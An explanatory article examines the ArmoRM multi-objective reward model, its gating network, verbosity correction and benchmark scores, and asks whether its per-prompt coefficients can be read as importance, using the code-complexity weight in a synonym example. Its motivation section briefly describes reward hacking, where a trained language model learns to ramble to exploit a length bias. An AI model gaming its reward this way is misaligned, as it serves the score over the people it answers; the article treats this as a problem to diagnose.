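# Reading the per-objective coefficients of a multi-objective reward model, or only its overall score

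## What are the coefficients of a multi-objective reward model, and where do they come from?

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a score that stands in for human preference, with higher scores for responses people should like more. A multi-objective reward model first rates the response on several named qualities, or objectives, such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. It then multiplies each rating by a coefficient and adds up the results. In some designs the coefficients change from prompt to prompt. They could show how much each objective matters in an answer to that prompt, or they may only reflect which ratings happened to track people's choices in the training data. Deciding between these readings requires knowing how the coefficients are produced.

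### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry loss

Developers use reward models because people cannot rate every response a language model writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists further uses, including filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N candidate responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Each of these uses needs only one number per response.

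The usual training data are pairs. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices with scores. If $R(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

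Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Training lowers this loss over many pairs, which pushes the scores of preferred responses above those of rejected ones. Nathan Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 0.9 can therefore be judged good or bad only by comparison with another score. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so any order-preserving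 transformation of the true reward would work.

### Why predict several ratings?

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They objected that a model that only ranks responses gives no reason for its ranking, and that preference pairs discard information. Many pairs began as ratings. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 rated responses for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also gave an overall score. Developers then turned these ratings into pairs, using either the overall score or the average of the other four. A pair with scores of 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues saw no justification for discarding this difference, and trained on the ratings themselves.

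ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and dates from May and June 2024. Stronger reward models have appeared since, but it remains a convenient reference design because its developers released the weights and described every step. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) still covers ArmoRM, the only one of its five reward models that predicts a vector of named objectives.

### Stage one: nineteen heads with names

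ArmoRM starts from an existing reward model. In their blog post announcing ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) identify that model as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model built on Meta's Llama-3 8B. They removed the reward model's final output layer and kept the rest as a backbone, which turns text into a list of numbers called features. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the features $f(x,y)$ are the activations of the last remaining layer at the last token, the final piece of text the network reads.

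On top of the backbone they placed 19 heads, one for each objective. A head is an output that predicts the rating on its objective, and in ArmoRM it is a linear function of the features. If $w_i$ holds the weights of head $i$, its head score is $r_i(x,y) = w_i^\top f(x,y)$. The training loss is the squared distance between the head scores and the ratings $\rho_i$ in the data:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{rated}} \big( w_i^\top f(x,y) - \rho_i \big)^2 .$$

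The paper's general formula also allows the backbone to be trained, but Wang and colleagues kept it frozen and fitted only the heads, using off-the-shelf linear regression on a CPU.

The sum includes only the objectives for which an example has a rating. This matters because the ratings came from eight datasets, and hardly any example has ratings from more than one.

| Rating dataset | Examples | Objectives |
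|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | safety (safe or unsafe) |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
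| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | rating by a language-model judge |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own; shares instruction following with UltraFeedback |

Since the backbone is frozen and the loss skips missing ratings, training amounts to fitting 19 separate regressions. The code-complexity head was trained only on the coding examples, but it produces a number for any response, including one that contains no code.

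The datasets used different scales, so Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings to lie between 0 and 1; for safety, "safe" became 1 and "unsafe" became 0. They kept similar objectives from different datasets separate because different judges had applied different rubrics. Two hundred annotators based in the United States rated HelpSteer, and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. ArmoRM therefore has a helpfulness head for each of these datasets, and separate heads for HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, which are similar. It also has several heads that predict a general verdict, such as UltraFeedback's overall score and Capybara's overall quality. A large coefficient on one of those would explain little about why the model gave a response a high score.

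### Stage two: a gate without labels

Nineteen head scores do not yet rank anything. The simplest way to combine them is a fixed set of coefficients for all prompts, which Wang and colleagues considered too rigid. They added a gate, a small neural network that reads the prompt and sets how much each head counts. The gate receives the backbone's features for the prompt alone, $f(x)$, passes them through three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and produces 19 raw numbers $z_i$. A softmax function turns these into gate weights:

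$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j(x)}}, \qquad g_i(x) > 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x) = 1.$$

The overall score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} c_i(x)\, r_i(x,y),$$

where the coefficient $c_i(x)$ is the number that finally multiplies head score $i$. The coefficients are the gate weights after a correction meant to stop the model from favouring long responses. Because the gate never sees the response, the coefficients are the same for every response to a given prompt.

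To train the gate, Wang and colleagues froze the backbone and the heads and minimised the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x,y_{\text{rejected}})]\big).$$

Ratings lie between 0 and 1 and gate weights sum to 1, so overall scores tend to lie close together. The scaling factor $\beta$, which started at 100 and changed during training, magnifies the differences between them. Multiplying a lead of 0.05 by 100 raises the corresponding probability from 51% to more than 99%.

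The ten datasets contain roughly a million pairs. Of these, 340,000 come from UltraFeedback, 200,000 from Prometheus 2 and 157,000 from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses. The rest include pairs on safety, coding and step-by-step mathematics. Training took less than ten minutes on a single graphics processor.

None of these pairs comes with a label for what the gate weights should be. No annotator marked a prompt as one where honesty ought to count for 30%. The loss itself makes clear what the gate learns instead. For one pair, let $\Delta_i$ be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one on head $i$, after the verbosity correction, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. Differentiating the loss with respect to the gate's raw output gives

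$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = -\beta\,(1-p)\; g_i \Big(\Delta_i - \sum_j g_j \Delta_j\Big).$$

Training moves $z_i$ in the opposite direction to this derivative. A head gains weight if it separated the chosen response from the rejected one by more than the weighted average of all heads, and loses weight if it separated them by less. The change is largest when the model was wrong or unsure. The derivative doesn't depend on the heads' names, so the gate would have learned the same weights if someone had swapped the labels "honesty" and "code complexity" before this stage.

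Each head is named after the quality on which people or models rated responses, while the gate weights come from whatever combination of heads best predicts preferences on prompts with similar features. Training does not test whether the best predictor is also the quality a person would call relevant, so that remains an open question.

Some of the preference labels derive from the same ratings that trained the heads. About a third of the pairs come from UltraFeedback, and their "preference" is just a comparison of GPT-4's ratings. On these pairs, the gate can do well by finding any mix of heads that reproduces the rule used to turn ratings into pairs.

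### Four quantities to look at

A user of ArmoRM can inspect four different things, and it is easy to take one for another.

| Quantity | Definition | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Head score | $r_i(x,y)$, the predicted rating on one objective | prompt and response |
| Coefficient | $c_i(x)$, the multiplier of that head score | prompt only |
| Contribution | $c_i(x) \times r_i(x,y)$ | prompt and response |
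| Overall score | the sum of all contributions | prompt and response |

The objective with the largest coefficient does not always add the most to the overall score. Take an invented example with three heads. Suppose that for some prompt the coefficients are 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.4 for correctness and −0.2 for verbosity, and that a response has head scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The contributions are then 0.30, 0.36 and −0.08, and the overall score is 0.58. Helpfulness has the largest coefficient, but correctness adds the most to the score. A high head score means only that the response did well on that objective, and it has little effect on the overall score if the coefficient is close to zero.

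The released model returns the head scores, the gate weights and the overall score. Code in its model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model* by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, derives the coefficients from the gate weights, multiplies them by the head scores, and checks that the products add up to the overall score to within 0.001. The decomposition therefore shows how the score is calculated, rather than an explanation added afterwards by a separate method, so any doubt is about what the numbers mean.

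The demonstration prints the three largest coefficients but not the contributions. For a question about synonyms, the largest coefficient is the one for code complexity. The same model card also offers shorter code for everyday use, which returns only the overall score.

### The designers' case for reading inside the score

Wang and colleagues wanted the objectives to make the reward model easier to inspect, as well as accurate. Language models trained against a reward model often learn to score high without producing responses people like, which is called reward hacking. In a familiar case, the reward model favours long responses regardless of quality, so the language model learns to ramble. A developer who had only the overall score would see it rising but not why. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a score that breaks down into 40% for helpfulness and 60% for length.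 The developer could then see the bias and fix it by making the score depend entirely on helpfulness. More broadly, they hoped that people could check whether a reward model decides as humans do before anyone trains a language model against it.

The argument describes well what a developer would want, but it assumes a lot about the numbers. The 40% and 60% are shares of a score, so they correspond to contributions, whereas the published demonstration displays coefficients. The repair also assumes that the helpfulness head measures helpfulness apart from length. If that head gives higher scores to longer responses, a score that rests entirely on it still rewards length. Wang and colleagues were aware of this problem. They corrected the gate weights because, they report, most of their objectives correlate strongly with verbosity.

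The designers justify the gate with a second expectation, that each coefficient should reflect how much its objective matters for the prompt. On prompts that could easily provoke an unsafe response, they wrote, the safety objective should have a large coefficient, because a safe response ought to rank above an unsafe one. On mathematics problems, safety matters less and the objectives related to helpfulness should dominate. This is their motivation for building the gate, but the training loss doesn't require the pattern. It will emerge only to the extent that the safety head is the one that best separates chosen from rejected responses on risky prompts.

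### What the developers tested

Wang and colleagues ran the RewardBench test, a set of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing yields 50%. The RewardBench total is a weighted average of four main categories, which count fully, and a group of older test sets, which counts half.

| RewardBench category | ArmoRM | Bradley-Terry model that supplied the backbone |
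|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Total | 89.0 | 83.6 |

ArmoRM ranked first on the public leaderboard when it was released. It outscored GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge (84.2) and came close to a reward model with 340 billion parameters (89.3). Nearly all of its gain over the backbone's original model came from Chat Hard and Reasoning, with a smaller part from Safety. ArmoRM adds rating data, heads, a gate and the gate's own preference data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of any one change.

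These figures are from 2024. By September 2025, ArmoRM ranked 24th on the RewardBench leaderboard, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes the benchmark as no longer relevant for the strongest reward models, partly because their scores leave little room for improvement. It also objects that GPT-4 determined the right answers for some of the Chat Hard prompts, which favours reward models that learned from GPT-4's judgements. This objection applies to ArmoRM because its largest source of ratings, UltraFeedback, consists of such judgements, and ArmoRM gained most on Chat Hard. How much of the gain this accounts for is unknown.

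Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared ArmoRM with newer models on RewardBench and six later benchmarks. They trained their own models on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss with no named objectives.

| Benchmark | ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.6 billion) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion, Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
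| RewardBench | 90.4 | 85.2 | 93.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 61.3 | 78.2 |
| PPE, human preference | 60.6 | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.6 | 68.3 | 75.1 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 74.5 | 81.2 |
| RM-Bench | 69.2 | 74.4 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench | 59.7 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Average | 67.4 | 70.9 | 79.3 |

The RewardBench figure for ArmoRM differs a little between sources; *Skywork-Reward* (2024) lists 90.8, the plain average of the four main categories. On RewardBench 2, the model must pick one correct response out of four, so guessing yields only 25%. RM-Bench varies the style and length of responses to test whether a reward model is easily swayed, and ArmoRM's average on it combines very different scores. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 80.4 on the easy pairs and 55.8 on the hard ones, which is not far above guessing.

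The smallest Skywork model has a higher average than ArmoRM, with less than a tenth of the parameters. Liu and colleagues were testing their own models, but Malik and colleagues independently found another model in the series at the top of RewardBench 2. So better data has improved preference prediction more than named objectives have. Liu and colleagues also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 often brought no improvement elsewhere, and the step from 83.6 to 89.0 falls within that range.

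All of these benchmarks test only the order of the overall scores, so a model could do well on every one of them even if its coefficients meant nothing to a reader. The June 2024 preprint contains no other test. For the version published that November, Wang and colleagues added one comparison, in which they replaced the gate with a single learned set of fixed weights and accuracy fell from 89.0 to 84.9. This is good evidence that weights that vary with the prompt predict preferences better, but not that they vary for the reasons the designers intended. Neither version reports the safety coefficient for risky prompts or for mathematics problems, or whether the objectives with large coefficients were the ones that decided a comparison. The published paper's limitations section covers the model's size, the reliance on one benchmark and the restriction to English. In it, Wang and colleagues also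 warn that malicious actors might exploit the model's interpretability to find its weaknesses, which assumes that the coefficients can be interpreted.

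## Why did a question about synonyms put its largest coefficient on code complexity?

The demonstration on ArmoRM's model card runs the model on one prompt and one response. The prompt is "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?" and the response is a bare list of nine words, with "Stunning" in it twice. Wang and colleagues say they drew the example at random from HelpSteer's validation set, so they apparently did not choose it to make the model look good. The gate's training data included 37,000 HelpSteer pairs, so it probably contained similar prompts. Of the 19 coefficients, the code prints the three largest by absolute value.

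| Head | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity (CodeUltraFeedback) | 0.19922 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.10864 |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.07861 |

Instruction following is an obvious criterion for judging an answer to this question. A low value on verbosity might also seem reasonable, because someone who asks for synonyms probably wants a short list. Code complexity makes no sense as a criterion here.

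### A user's question and a reply

The mismatch prompted a public thread on the model's page, titled *Why is the code-complexity coefficient so high in the demo example?* In it, icdt compared the printed coefficients with Wang and colleagues' expectation that safety would count heavily on risky prompts and little on mathematics problems. If the gate picks out what matters for the prompt, icdt wrote, it is interesting that code complexity ranks highest when no code is involved. He or she then asked whether it would be more useful to look only at the reward scores.

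"Reward scores" here could mean either ArmoRM's 19 head scores or its overall score. The head scores would show how the response did on each objective, but not how much each objective counted toward the overall score. The overall score would give the ranking but not the reasons for it.

One person who replied had also seen code-related objectives "used heavily in other domains" and called this an interesting research question. The reply contains no figures, so it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is. The same person suggested combining the objectives with fixed weights instead of the gate, as the developers of HelpSteer2 did.

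Fixed weights would not solve this puzzle, since any fixed weight on code complexity would apply to every prompt, including the question about synonyms. They would also lower accuracy on some kinds of prompt, as the category scores in Wang and colleagues' test of fixed weights show.

| RewardBench category | Fixed weights | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 90.2 | 92.2 |
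| Reasoning | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Prior sets | 75.3 | 74.3 |

The gate helped most on Chat Hard and Reasoning. It added only two points on Safety, which its designers had used to explain why coefficients should vary, and it did worse than the fixed weights on Chat. A request for synonyms looks more like a Chat prompt than a Chat Hard one, so the gate may not improve the ranking much on such prompts. This is a guess from category averages, and nobody has reported the comparison for this prompt.

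### Where the minus sign comes from

The gate's softmax makes every gate weight positive, so the minus sign on verbosity must come from a later step, the verbosity correction.

Since most of the heads correlate with verbosity, a sum of them with positive weights would favour verbose responses. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity head score from each head score. If $r_v$ is the score from HelpSteer's verbosity head, the corrected score of head $i$ is

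$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_v, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \operatorname{Corr}(r_i', r_v) = 0 .$$

The correlation is Spearman's, which compares the order of the responses on two heads rather than the scores themselves, and Wang and colleagues measured it on UltraFeedback. With the more familiar Pearson correlation, the penalty would have a simple formula,

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_v)}{\operatorname{Var}(r_v)},$$

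which is the slope of the line that best predicts head $i$ from the verbosity head. Spearman's version has no such formula, but the idea is the same. A head whose scores climb steeply with verbosity gets a large penalty, and a head unrelated to verbosity gets a penalty near zero. The penalties do not depend on the prompt.

The overall score is the sum of the corrected scores, each multiplied by its gate weight. Collecting everything that multiplies $r_v$ gives

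$$R = \sum_i g_i\,(r_i - \lambda_i r_v) = \sum_{i \neq v} g_i\, r_i \;+\; \Big(g_v - \sum_i \lambda_i g_i\Big)\, r_v .$$

For the other 18 heads, the coefficient is the gate weight. The verbosity coefficient is the verbosity head's gate weight minus the sum of the penalties, each multiplied by its head's gate weight. It is negative when that sum is larger than the verbosity head's gate weight.

The effect of the verbosity head's own gate weight, $g_v$, on the coefficient depends on $\lambda_v$, the penalty this head receives for its correlation with itself. The paper applies the correction to "each reward objective". Taken literally, this makes $\lambda_v = 1$, so the corrected verbosity score is always zero and $g_v$ cancels out of the coefficient. If the developers exempted the verbosity head, $\lambda_v = 0$ and $g_v$ counts in full. The paper does not specify which they did. The released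 model stores the correction as a 19-by-19 matrix in which verbosity is the fifth head. The fifth diagonal entry would show which they did, because it is 0 if $g_v$ cancels and 1 if it counts in full.

The verbosity coefficient can be negative whether or not its own gate weight cancels. Suppose a model has three heads, with gate weights of 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.4 for correctness and 0.1 for verbosity, and penalties of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.15 for correctness. Weighted by the gate, the penalties add up to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.16. The verbosity coefficient is −0.16 if its own gate weight cancels, and 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06 if it doesn't.

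Only the correction can make the verbosity coefficient negative, so the −0.10864 does not show that the gate learned to penalize long answers to this question. If $\lambda_v = 1$ and the other penalties are positive, the coefficient is negative for every prompt, even one that asks for a 5,000-word essay. The gate can then change the coefficient's size only by moving weight between heads with different penalties or onto the verbosity head. If $\lambda_v = 0$, the gate could make the coefficient positive by giving the verbosity head enough weight.

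A more verbose response tends to gain on ArmoRM's other heads and lose through the negative verbosity coefficient. The penalties are meant to make these effects roughly cancel, so the negative coefficient doesn't mean that ArmoRM prefers short responses overall. Wang and colleagues tuned the penalties on UltraFeedback as a whole, so the effects may not cancel for a particular prompt or for data from another source, such as this HelpSteer question. The correction also uses predicted verbosity rather than a word count, so it will penalise some long responses too little if the verbosity head underrates how verbose they are.

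The diagram of ArmoRM in the paper makes the minus sign easy to misread. It shows multipliers of 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.6 for correctness and −0.2 for verbosity, which the caption attributes to the gate. The gate defined in the text could not produce these numbers, because one is negative and the other two add up to 1.4.

The printed digits support the derivation. The demonstration runs the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Between 1/8 and 1/4, this format can store only multiples of 1/1024, and 0.19922 is 204/1024. Between 1/16 and 1/8, it can store only multiples of 1/2048, and 0.07861 is 161/2048. Both numbers therefore look like gate weights taken directly from the model. The absolute value of the verbosity coefficient lies between two storable values, 0.10840 and 0.10889, as expected of a sum the code computes afterwards at higher precision.

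### How large is 0.199?

If the gate split its weight evenly over 19 heads, each would get about 0.053. Code complexity has 3.8 times that amount, and instruction following has 1.5 times. Code complexity clearly leads, but about 0.80 of the gate weight is on the other 18 heads. (The released code also multiplies all gate weights by a stored number that starts at 1. These proportions assume that it stayed at 1, in line with the paper's definition of the gate.)

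An uneven split of this size is unlikely to be left over from the gate's random starting point. The configuration that RLHFlow, the project that hosts the model, published with it sets a "gating temperature" of 10. The gate divides its raw outputs by this number before applying the softmax, which pulls the gate weights towards an even split. For code complexity to receive 2.5 times the weight of instruction following, its raw output had to be higher by

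$$10 \times \ln\frac{0.19922}{0.07861} \approx 9.3 .$$

Without the temperature, the same gap would make one weight about 11,000 times the other. Training probably created this gap. Most likely, the code-complexity head helped to separate chosen from rejected responses on prompts that the backbone represents similarly. The number of coding examples does not explain the gap well, because CodeUltraFeedback supplied only about 5% of the pairs (50,000 of roughly a million), and the gate could have learned to reserve the code heads for prompts about code. The head may respond to something broader than its name suggests, or it may act as a proxy for other heads whose scores are correlated with its own.

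A list of three coefficients can also be misleading about the other 16. Each of those is positive and no larger than 0.0786, the smallest coefficient on the list. ArmoRM's five code heads could together hold anything from 0.20 to 0.51 of the gate weight. An even split across all heads would give them 0.26, so the demonstration cannot show whether code objectives as a group received more than their share on this prompt. The five UltraFeedback heads could together hold as much as 0.39, almost twice the weight of code complexity. Because Wang and colleagues kept similar objectives from different datasets separate, the weight on something like helpfulness may be spread over several heads, none of which looks important by itself.

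Verbosity could easily appear near the top of a list sorted by absolute value for many unrelated prompts, because its coefficient combines penalties from all the other heads. Every other coefficient is a single gate weight.

### What the response gained and lost

The model card gives enough information to calculate the contribution of only one head, verbosity. It prints the model's predictions for the five HelpSteer objectives beside the ratings in the dataset, on HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4. The code obtains these predictions by multiplying each head score by 5 and subtracting 0.5. Reversing this gives the head score:

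$$r = \frac{\text{predicted rating} + 0.5}{5}, \qquad r_v = \frac{1.297 + 0.5}{5} \approx 0.359 .$$

Verbosity therefore contributes −0.10864 × 0.359, or about −0.039. The other four HelpSteer objectives have known head scores but unknown coefficients. None of these coefficients can exceed 0.0786, so each contribution has an upper limit.

| HelpSteer objective | Dataset rating | Predicted rating | Head score | Contribution |
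|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.78 | 0.656 | between 0 and 0.052 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.86 | 0.672 | between 0 and 0.053 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.48 | 0.797 | between 0 and 0.063 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.38 | 0.377 | between 0 and 0.030 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.30 | 0.359 | −0.039 |

All five predictions are 0.14 to 0.70 points below the dataset's ratings, but one response is weak evidence of how accurate the heads are in general. The errors also affect the contributions. For example, if the verbosity head had predicted the dataset's rating of 2, its head score would have been 0.5 and its contribution −0.054.

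The demonstration gives the coefficient for code complexity but not the head score, so its contribution is unknown. The ratings behind this head ran from 0 to 1 after rescaling. If the head score is also in that range, the contribution is between 0 and 0.199. With a head score above 0.20, code complexity would add more to the overall score than verbosity subtracts, and above 0.32 it would add more than any of the HelpSteer objectives could. It may well have been the largest single contribution to this response's overall score, although it would be negligible if the head score were near zero. The demonstration doesn't print the overall score either, so the contribution can't be calculated as a share of the total.

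Even a large contribution would not show that code complexity affected a ranking. The model card's shorter code scores three responses to the synonym question: the original list of nine words, a numbered list of 15 synonyms with a sentence before and after it, and a refusal, "Sorry i cannot answer this." Since the gate takes only the prompt as input, the code-complexity coefficient is 0.199 for all three.

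If the code-complexity head gave all three responses the same score, it would raise their overall scores equally and leave their order unchanged. If it scored the long list 0.1 higher than the refusal, it would give the list a lead of 0.02 in overall score. With the scaling factor at its starting value of 100, that lead corresponds to a preference probability of 88%. The demonstration shows that the name of the head with the largest coefficient does not fit the prompt, but it does not show whether that head changed the order of any two answers, because the model card does not give the overall scores or the code-complexity scores for these three responses.

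## Can different coefficients give the same decisions?

ArmoRM's coefficient for code complexity is 0.199. If training could have put half of that weight on another head and still ranked responses almost identically, the coefficient would be partly an accident of training, and it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of how much code complexity matters to the model's rankings. Whether such a swap is possible depends on how the head scores vary together in the preference data.

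### What the Bradley-Terry loss leaves open

Consider a set of similar prompts, for which the coefficients are roughly the same. For a pair of responses, let $d_i$ be the difference between their scores on head $i$. The difference in overall score is the sum of the contribution differences:

$$R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)=\sum_i c_i\,d_i .$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the coefficients only through this sum. If a developer changes each coefficient by $\delta_i$, and $\sum_i \delta_i d_i$ is zero for every pair, the loss stays the same. Even unlimited data of the same kind would not help to choose between the old coefficients and the new ones, so statisticians would call these coefficients unidentified.

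An exact tie of this kind needs a head that duplicates a combination of other heads. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 17* explains for linear prediction, one coefficient can then take any value if another changes to compensate, so there are infinitely many best predictors. In UltraFeedback, which supplied training data for ArmoRM, GPT-4 gave the overall score separately from the four other ratings, so it is not exactly their average. If it had been, and the same examples had trained all five heads, linear regression would have made ArmoRM's overall-score head the exact average of the other four. Moving 0.04 of weight away from that head and giving 0.01 to each of the others would then have changed no score.

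Near-ties are more likely. If the coefficients $c$ minimise the average loss, then changing them by $\delta$ raises it by a limited amount:

$$L(c+\delta)-L(c)\;\le\;\frac{\beta^2}{8}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \delta_i\,d_i\Big)^2\Big].$$

The bound holds because the curvature of the loss for one pair is $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, which is at most $\beta^2/4$. Large changes in the coefficients can therefore raise the loss very little if they cancel out on most pairs.

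### Two heads that rise and fall together

Suppose the score differences from two heads each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.95. Model A has coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, and model B has 0.2 and 0.8. Someone reading the coefficients would conclude that A's overall score depends mostly on the first objective and B's mostly on the second.

The variance of A's overall score difference is 0.8² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.984, and B's is the same. Their covariance is 0.966, so the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.966/0.984, or about 0.98. If the differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of pairs that the models rank differently is

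$$\frac{\arccos(0.982)}{\pi}\approx 6\%.$$

In most of these pairs, both models give the two responses nearly equal scores. The two models also have nearly the same loss. With $\beta = 1$ and annotators who choose as A predicts, switching from A to B raises the average loss by at most 0.0045, while guessing on every pair gives a loss of 0.693.

What the data can determine becomes clearer if the overall score difference is split into two parts:

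$$c_1d_1+c_2d_2=\frac{c_1+c_2}{2}\,(d_1+d_2)\;+\;\frac{c_1-c_2}{2}\,(d_1-d_2).$$

The sum of the coefficients multiplies $d_1+d_2$, which varies a lot from pair to pair, while their difference multiplies $d_1-d_2$, which is close to zero for almost every pair. The variance of $d_1+d_2$ is 39 times that of $d_1-d_2$ (a ratio of 1.95 to 0.05), so in ordinary linear regression the estimated difference between the coefficients would have 39 times the sampling variance of their estimated sum. The ratio is somewhat lower for the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives less weight to pairs with a clear winner.

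| Correlation between the heads | Variance ratio, $d_1+d_2$ to $d_1-d_2$ | Pairs that A and B rank differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 3% |

Suppose the true coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, and there is enough data to estimate their sum with a standard error of 0.05. The standard error of their difference is then about 0.31. In 95% of repeated samples, the estimated sum would fall between 0.90 and 1.10, while the estimated first coefficient would fall between 0.19 and 0.81. The first coefficients of models A and B are both within that range.

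A reader can therefore trust the total weight on a group of collinear heads even when the split within the group is close to arbitrary. This advantage grows with the size of the group. For five heads with pairwise correlations of 0.9, the variance ratio is 46 to 1. ArmoRM's five UltraFeedback heads could plausibly form such a group, since they all learned from GPT-4's ratings of the same responses. Their total would measure the weight on whatever the five have in common, perhaps GPT-4's general approval of a response, and none of the five names would describe it exactly. Heads should be grouped by their correlations, since two heads with similar names may behave differently.

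### Coefficients depend on the heads' units

Adding up coefficients makes sense only if the heads use comparable units. If a developer doubles every score from one head and halves its coefficient, every contribution and every decision stays the same, so the objective matters exactly as much as before despite its smaller coefficient.

Psychologists who predict outcomes from test scores deal with this by standardising each predictor, so that all have the same variance. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) gives the example of American graduate admissions, where test scores run from 500 to 800 for serious applicants and grade averages from 3.0 to 4.0. Comparing or equalising the weights on these numbers would make no sense without standardising them first.

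ArmoRM's ratings share a scale from 0 to 1, but its heads can still differ in how much their scores vary between responses. Suppose that, for questions like the one about synonyms, score differences have a standard deviation of 0.02 on the code-complexity head and 0.10 on the instruction-following head (both figures are invented). Multiplying by the coefficients gives 0.004 for code complexity and 0.008 for instruction following, so the head with the smaller coefficient would have twice the effect on the ranking. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of that head's score differences on similar prompts gives a fairer comparison between heads.

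Training might lead the gate to give weight even to a head that scores every response to a prompt the same and so cannot affect their order. Gate weights sum to 1, so weight on a constant head shrinks the weights on all the others, which pulls the overall scores together and the predicted probabilities towards 50%. On prompts where annotators' choices are hard to predict, that would lower the loss. Part of the 0.199 weight on code complexity could come from this effect, if that head's corrected scores barely vary on such prompts. The verbosity head would have exactly this effect if its own penalty is 1, because its corrected score is then always zero. This explanation follows from ArmoRM's design, but Wang and colleagues report no test of it.

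### Why prediction tolerates inexact weights

Psychologists had noticed decades earlier that very different weights often predict equally well. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much explained variance is lost when a coefficient is wrong. If a standardised predictor correlates at 0.9 with the outcome, its best coefficient is 0.9, which explains 81% of the variance. Any coefficient from 0.8 to 1.0 still explains at least 80%, because the loss is the square of the error in the coefficient.

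With several predictors, the loss also depends on how the errors combine. The loss in explained variance is $\gamma^\top \Sigma\,\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the list of errors and $\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix of the predictors. In the two-head example, replacing (0.8, 0.2) with (0.2, 0.8) gives errors of −0.6 and +0.6 and a loss of 0.036. Errors of +0.6 on both heads would give a loss of 1.404, which is 39 times as large.

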